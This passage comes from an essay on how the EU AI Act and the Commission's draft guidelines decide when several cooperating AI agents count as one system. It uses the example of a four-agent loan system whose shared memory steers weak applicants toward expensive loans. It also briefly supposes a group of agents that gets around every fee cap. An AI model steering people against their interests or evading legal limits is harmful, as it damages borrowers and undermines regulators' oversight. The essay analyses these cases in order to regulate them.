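A calculation could give extra weight to poor people's losses, which would remove some of the disagreement in the second case. But somebody would have to choose the weight, the kind of judgement Birch wants a panel to make. The panel could use the calculation to find out whether its choice matters. At *p* = 0.3, the joint test is worth running if a dollar lost by an applicant counts for at least a sixth of a dollar spent by the bank, and few panels would choose a lower weight.

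## Whether the law can say when several agents are one system

A citizens' panel could decide whether a joint test of the loan system is worth its cost, but the law might in effect require one anyway. The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used for credit scoring. To work out its duties, the bank needs to know whether its four agents are one AI system or several, which is a different question from whether they are one agent.

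### What the statutes define

The AI Act does not define an agent. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) say this was deliberate, because lawmakers wanted to regulate AI systems whatever their design. Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system by several elements. *Mind the Gap*, a survey by Osmond and Jego (2026), shows that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses a very similar definition. The California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy also uses a very similar one.

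| Element | EU AI Act | OECD | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Engineered or machine-based system |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | Varying levels | Varying levels |
| Adapting after deployment | Possible but not necessary | Varies between systems | Not mentioned |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
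| Inference | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | The same | The same |
| Examples of outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | The same | None |
| Effect | Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments | The same | The same |

The differences hardly matter here. Adaptation after deployment is optional under the EU definition, so its absence from California's doesn't change which systems qualify. An AI agent easily meets all the conditions in the table, but so does a spam filter trained on examples of emails to block.

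Each of the three definitions describes a system in the singular without specifying where one system ends and the next begins, so the bank can't use them to count its systems. A definition of "machine" could similarly fit both a car and its engine. The credit scorer infers a score from an applicant's data, so it is an AI system. The four agents together infer an offer from an application, so the group seems to be an AI system too. Four agents can form 15 groups (four single agents, six pairs, four groups of three and the full set), and any group whose members exchange data could meet the definition.

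The word "objectives" doesn't narrow this down, because a scorer's objective can simply be the task its developer gave it. A system doesn't need a goal of its own in the sense that interests List or Pettit.

### An orchestrator with three sub-agents

Nannini and colleagues discuss an orchestrator that delegates to three sub-agents, one each for retrieving information, writing code and drafting emails. They say this could be one AI system or four, depending on whether companies place the sub-agents on the market independently or use them only as internal components.

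By this test, the loan system contains at least four AI systems if companies A to D each sell their agent as a separate product. If company A had built all four agents and sold them only as a package, it would contain one. The software and the steering could be identical in both cases.

The number of systems affects how much work the Act requires and who has to do it. Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, its provider (broadly, the company that develops it and supplies it under its own name) must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. This is called a conformity assessment. Nannini and colleagues expect providers to do most of these assessments themselves for the uses on the Act's list. If the three sub-agents are separate high-risk systems, each has to meet the requirements, whereas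 a single assessment covers them all if they are components of one system.

A single assessment may not be easier. Nannini and colleagues point out that a system with *k* tools that acts in *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* paths. With five tools and eight steps, that is 390,625 paths, too many to test individually. But four separate assessments could all succeed and still miss the steering.

When the parts come from different companies, it can also be unclear who the provider is. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A company also becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Nannini and colleagues think these rules may apply at several layers of the chain, so each company has to check whether it has become a provider. The bank would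 normally count as the deployer because it uses the agents under its own authority, but it could become a provider too.

### A system that changes after the assessment

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act tacitly assumes that people can draw a clear boundary around a system when they deploy it, that the system's risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. The paper argues that these assumptions can easily fail when agents act and adapt by themselves.

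The boundary is hardest to draw if the orchestrator can choose its helpers. Suppose it uses C's credit scorer during the assessment but later finds another scorer through an online registry. Nannini and colleagues say that the assessment then describes a set of tools that the system may no longer use. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers, but the provider cannot sign one in advance with a supplier that the software has not yet found. Companies that only operate tools that agents call at run time fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories.

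The four agents' shared memory changes even if the agents stay the same. A "substantial modification" under the Act includes a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. Nugteren objects that this treats modifications as separate events, but an agent may adapt continuously. In the loan system, every accepted offer changes the record a little.

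Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of a system's tools, memory and rules, and comparing its current behaviour with its behaviour during the assessment. The bank could set a limit in advance, for example that the share of weak applicants who receive the expensive loan may not rise by more than five percentage points without a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk system can't currently satisfy the Act if nobody can trace its drift. That conclusion could give a bank a stronger reason to track the shared memory than any theory of group agency does.

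### Paragraphs 75 and 76 of the Commission's draft

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most direct official answer so far to the question of when several agents are one system. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June.

The Commission's draft guidelines do not seem to have been finalised yet. In September the software industry was still asking for changes to "the final Guidelines", and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) did not include their adoption in its list of the latest official developments on 24 November. It is therefore unclear which of the draft's rules will remain. The guidelines will be the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and a court could read the Act differently. The rules for listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring apply only from 2 December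 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026.

Paragraph 75 concerns AI systems that form part of a more complex one. If their combined intended purpose or their joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision", the Commission treats the whole configuration as a single AI system. An influence is material if it affects the substance of a decision and so its outcome. The rule applies only "for the purpose of high-risk classification", so it doesn't determine how many systems there are for other purposes, such as a lawsuit.

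The Commission's reason is that developers could otherwise avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts. It therefore assesses "split architectures" as a whole. This matters because Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. A provider can claim the exemption if its system does any of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
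- improves the result of something a person has already finished
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing files

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation. Under paragraph 75, a part that could qualify by itself loses the exemption if the overall system influences key aspects of a high-risk decision.

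The Commission extends this to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided that the actions or components together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The provider defines a system's intended purpose and must classify the system before putting it on the market or into service. The loan system would be high-risk because it evaluates people's credit. The steering does not affect the classification because nobody intended it.

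Paragraph 76 allows two exceptions. A procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can still be exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A separable component is outside the high-risk rules altogether if it goes into service independently and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

The draft doesn't define "genuinely separable", and its examples don't fully settle what the term means. The Commission would exempt a tool that translates applications for public benefits because translation, though a necessary step, doesn't decide who is eligible. Yet mistranslating "I support two children" as "I support no children" could change the outcome. Perhaps the Commission requires only that the tool not be designed to evaluate anyone, even if its mistakes could do harm.

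Paragraph 90 makes the boundary less clear. Read literally, it denies the exemption to any AI system that is part of a complex interconnected system, "such as agentic AI systems", even if that part can be separated. It then refers to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, but the Commission presumably meant paragraph 75. If so, the condition about a shared high-risk purpose should apply here too, and the Commission could easily say so in the final text.

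### The loan system under the draft

Annex III of the Act lists AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The loan system clearly does this if it lends to consumers, but how to classify its parts is less clear.

| Agent | Assessed alone | Assessed with the others |
|---|---|---|
| C's credit scorer | High-risk | High-risk |
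| B's document checker | Could be exempt if it only sorts files and extracts data | Probably loses the exemption, because its figures feed the credit score |
| D's customer negotiator | Probably not high-risk if it only sets prices and makes offers | Part of a high-risk system that combines scoring with pricing |
| A's orchestrator | Could be exempt if it only passes files along | Part of the same high-risk system, because it also suggests loans |

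Whether the bank counts one system or four matters most for the negotiator. Under the draft, a system that only sets prices is not on the list, even if it relies on a credit score from elsewhere, but a system that evaluates credit and sets prices in one integrated process is on it. If the bank counted four systems, the rules would cover the scorer but might not cover the negotiator, whose record of accepted offers drives the steering. If it counted one, its risk assessment would also have to cover the offers.

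The document checker raises a different problem, because the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. If company B sold its checker mainly to find forged payslips, the draft would place it outside the credit-scoring category, even if the bank used the results when evaluating applicants. Paragraph 75 removes exemptions under Article 6(3), but the fraud exception is in Annex III itself. The draft doesn't make clear whether a fraud detector becomes part of a single high-risk system when it shares a memory with a credit scorer.

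The bank couldn't avoid the classification by having an employee approve every loan. The Commission says that human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose. Human involvement can only help show that the system's own task is minor, and evaluating a borrower is not a minor task.

The bank also couldn't assume that a complaints agent it added would be a separate system. The draft places systems that handle complaints about loan decisions outside the credit-scoring category, as long as they don't also evaluate credit. But if the complaints agent wrote to the shared memory and the scorer used those entries, the agent would be contributing to later credit decisions. It would be easier to treat as separate if it kept its own files and the scorer couldn't read them.

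The type of loan also matters. If the bank used the same four agents only to lend to companies, they would not be evaluating natural persons, and the credit-scoring category would not apply. The Commission also excludes special loans, such as travel loans, because it doesn't consider them essential services. In either case, the bank would have no reason under paragraph 75 to count the agents as one, although they would work together as before.

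### The objection from makers of low-risk parts

The software industry group BSA objects to this approach in *Draft Guidelines … Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (September 2026). Suppose company B sells a harmless document checker and the bank later connects it to a credit scorer. BSA fears that B would then have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems because of a decision it didn't make, couldn't prevent and may not know about.

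BSA argues that Article 25 already deals with such cases. If a company changes a low-risk system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, that company becomes the provider and, in BSA's view, should alone be responsible. It says that making the original developer responsible too would leave regulators and users unsure whom to hold responsible. BSA also complains that "genuinely separable" and "material influence" are too vague, and that "material influence" could cover an entire business process. It wants the Commission to make paragraphs 75, 76 and 90 consistent with Article 25.

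The Commission's concern about circumvention is a good reply to part of this. A developer could divide a credit evaluation among three modules. The first extracts an applicant's income, the second finds past borrowers with similar incomes, and the third shows a bank employee how many of them failed to repay. Each module might pass as preparatory work on its own, but together they show the employee how risky the applicant is. A rule that applied only to individual modules would reward the developer for dividing the system.

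This reply is strongest when one company designs the split, and weaker when the bank buys a part from a supplier that had no such plan. However, the supplier's risk may be smaller than BSA suggests. The draft says the exemption matters only for systems whose intended purpose already puts them on the high-risk list. If B sells a general tool for reading forms, the tool may never have needed the exemption, in which case B has no exemption to lose. But if B advertises its checker as a way to help banks evaluate borrowers, it should expect the rules for evaluating borrowers to apply.

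BSA also says that other paragraphs of the draft treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk wherever high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, unless the provider consistently prevents them. A general form reader built on a large language model might therefore fall under the rules through those paragraphs. BSA considers that standard impossible to meet, because a general-purpose system can by its nature serve many purposes.

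The two sides could agree on when several agents count as one system and still disagree about who must do the compliance work. Paragraph 75 classifies the combined system but doesn't name its provider. The final guidelines could say that whoever combines the parts is the provider of the whole, while suppliers only have to give that company the information and technical access it needs. The bank would then have to assess all four agents together, and B would not have to run a high-risk assessment of a checker it sold as a general tool. This would meet BSA's main concern without letting anyone avoid the rules by splitting a system.

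It would not help where nobody clearly combined the parts, for instance where A's orchestrator found the other agents itself. As with liability, one could argue that A or the bank combined them by letting the orchestrator choose, but neither would have known which parts to assess.

### Agents with no common purpose

Nugteren welcomes paragraph 75 but points out that it applies only when the parts jointly serve a single high-risk purpose. Agents under separate control can also cause harm together without such a purpose, and the draft doesn't cover them.

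Suppose a comparison website uses an agent that ranks loans by how often people accept them. A lender uses a marketing agent to write a personal offer for each visitor, and a borrower uses a budgeting agent that recommends whichever loan she can get fastest. Each agent adapts to the others, and people with little savings drift towards expensive loans. The result resembles the bank's steering. But no agent evaluates anybody's credit, and no company intended the three to be a system, so there is no combined intended purpose for a regulator to examine.

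This gap can affect even agents that are already high-risk. Article 72(2) requires a high-risk provider, where relevant, to analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. Nugteren objects that each provider sees only its own system's interactions and that the Act has no mechanism for providers to combine their findings. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report them to national authorities. If a harmful pattern depends on both a model and a system, it may not appear in either report.

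One possible remedy is to classify an agent as high-risk once it is autonomous enough, whatever its purpose. Nugteren thinks this deserves serious consideration, but would also weigh whether an agent can start tasks unprompted and how sensitive its tools are. For example, a tool that can move money is much more sensitive than one that only searches the web.

Such a threshold would cover more agents, but it wouldn't solve the counting problem. The three agents in the example could each fall below it and still steer borrowers together. To catch them, a regulator would have to measure the group's autonomy, after first deciding which agents belong to the group. Nugteren's proposals for verifiable agent identifiers and interaction logs, which resemble Srinivasan's, may be more useful. They would let investigators reconstruct which agents took part in a harmful pattern without first deciding that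 the participants were one system.

### What officials mean by "agentic AI"

Public bodies disagree about what the words mean, so official guidance outside the statutes offers no agreed way of counting agents either. Osmond and Jego compare definitions from several of these bodies. The European Commission gives another in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of its help service for companies.

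| Source | What "agentic AI" means | Does it need several agents? |
|---|---|---|
| European Data Protection Supervisor | An orchestrator that coordinates several sub-agents | Yes |
| European Commission's report on the agentic AI landscape | A multi-agent system in which each agent does a subtask | Yes |
| European Commission's help service | Sometimes a more sophisticated configuration of several agents | Sometimes |
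| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Language models integrated with other tools, able to plan and act | No |
| New Zealand's business ministry | A system that designs its own workflow and uses tools to do tasks for someone | No |

Under the first two definitions, the loan system is one agentic AI made up of four AI agents. Under New Zealand's definition, each of the four could be an agentic AI, and the whole could be a fifth. These definitions are guidance and don't decide how the AI Act applies, but they could cause trouble if copied into a contract. A supplier that promised to report "every agentic AI system" it operated might honestly list either one system or five.

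Osmond and Jego think it is a mistake to define agentic AI by the number of agents. A single model that runs in a loop and can change a live database may do a lot of harm, while several models that only exchange messages may do very little. They want regulators to focus on the instructions, permissions and code that determine what a system can do. This is sensible advice for judging how dangerous a system is, but it doesn't tell the bank how many agents it has. Their own definition covers any autonomous system that pursues goals by using tools, external systems "and other agents", which could describe the orchestrator alone or the whole loan system.

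They also criticise official definitions for describing software as if it reasoned and decided like a person. Singapore's general AI framework of 2020, for example, defined AI as technology that tries to simulate human traits such as reasoning and learning. In 2026 Singapore published a separate framework for agentic AI. According to Nugteren, it recognises that interacting agents can create risks at the level of the whole system, and that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others.

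This resembles the concern behind paragraph 75, but Singapore's framework is a model for organisations to follow, not a statute that sorts systems into legal categories. A bank can follow it by examining how its agents interact, without first settling how many systems they form. The EU has to count systems because someone must know which one to assess, register and hold to the requirements. But the Commission calls its views on AI agents "only preliminary", and in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible subject for future work.

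### Whether one system means one agent

If the final guidelines keep paragraph 75, the bank may have to tell a regulator that its four agents are a single AI system. That would not show that they are a single agent, because the definition of an AI system is broad enough to include systems without agency. Under the draft, three fixed programs that together calculate a credit score could also be one AI system, even if none of them planned anything or adjusted to an obstacle.

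The reverse inference fails too. Suppose the loan system were a group agent that got around every fee cap. If it lent only to companies, the rule about split systems would not require anyone to count it as one system. The legal classification can depend on whether a group's customers are people or companies, which has no bearing on whether the group pursues a goal.

Even within the AI Act, the count can vary with the legal question. A group may count as four systems when the question is which products companies place on the market, but it counts as one when the question is whether the combination is high-risk. People who think the answer depends on the purpose can cite this as an example of how institutions already work. It is not evidence against a single test for agency, though, because the Act does not address agency. List could accept both legal counts and still hold that there is one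 fact about whether the group is an agent.

The legal criteria may still pick out some features that matter to agency. A regulator who asks whether a part is genuinely separable has to find out how much the other parts depend on it, which is also worth knowing when judging whether the group is an agent. If every part worked just as well without the rest, it would be hard to argue that the group has a goal of its own. But dependence alone doesn't make a system an agent, since a car's wheels depend on its engine and a car has no goals.

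A law could match its count of systems more closely to the number of agents if there were a reason to. Arbel and colleagues have such a reason, because they want penalties to deter the AI systems themselves. The AI Act instead places its duties on companies, so a regulator can make the bank or company A run an assessment without knowing the software's goals.

This makes "AI system" a useful term for testers. They can use it to examine the four agents together without claiming that the agents have a common goal, and it already carries legal duties. But company D may read more into the classification and cite it in court as proof that the system chose to steer people. The provider would have made the classification before launch, based on the system's intended purpose, so it can't be evidence of what the agents did afterward.
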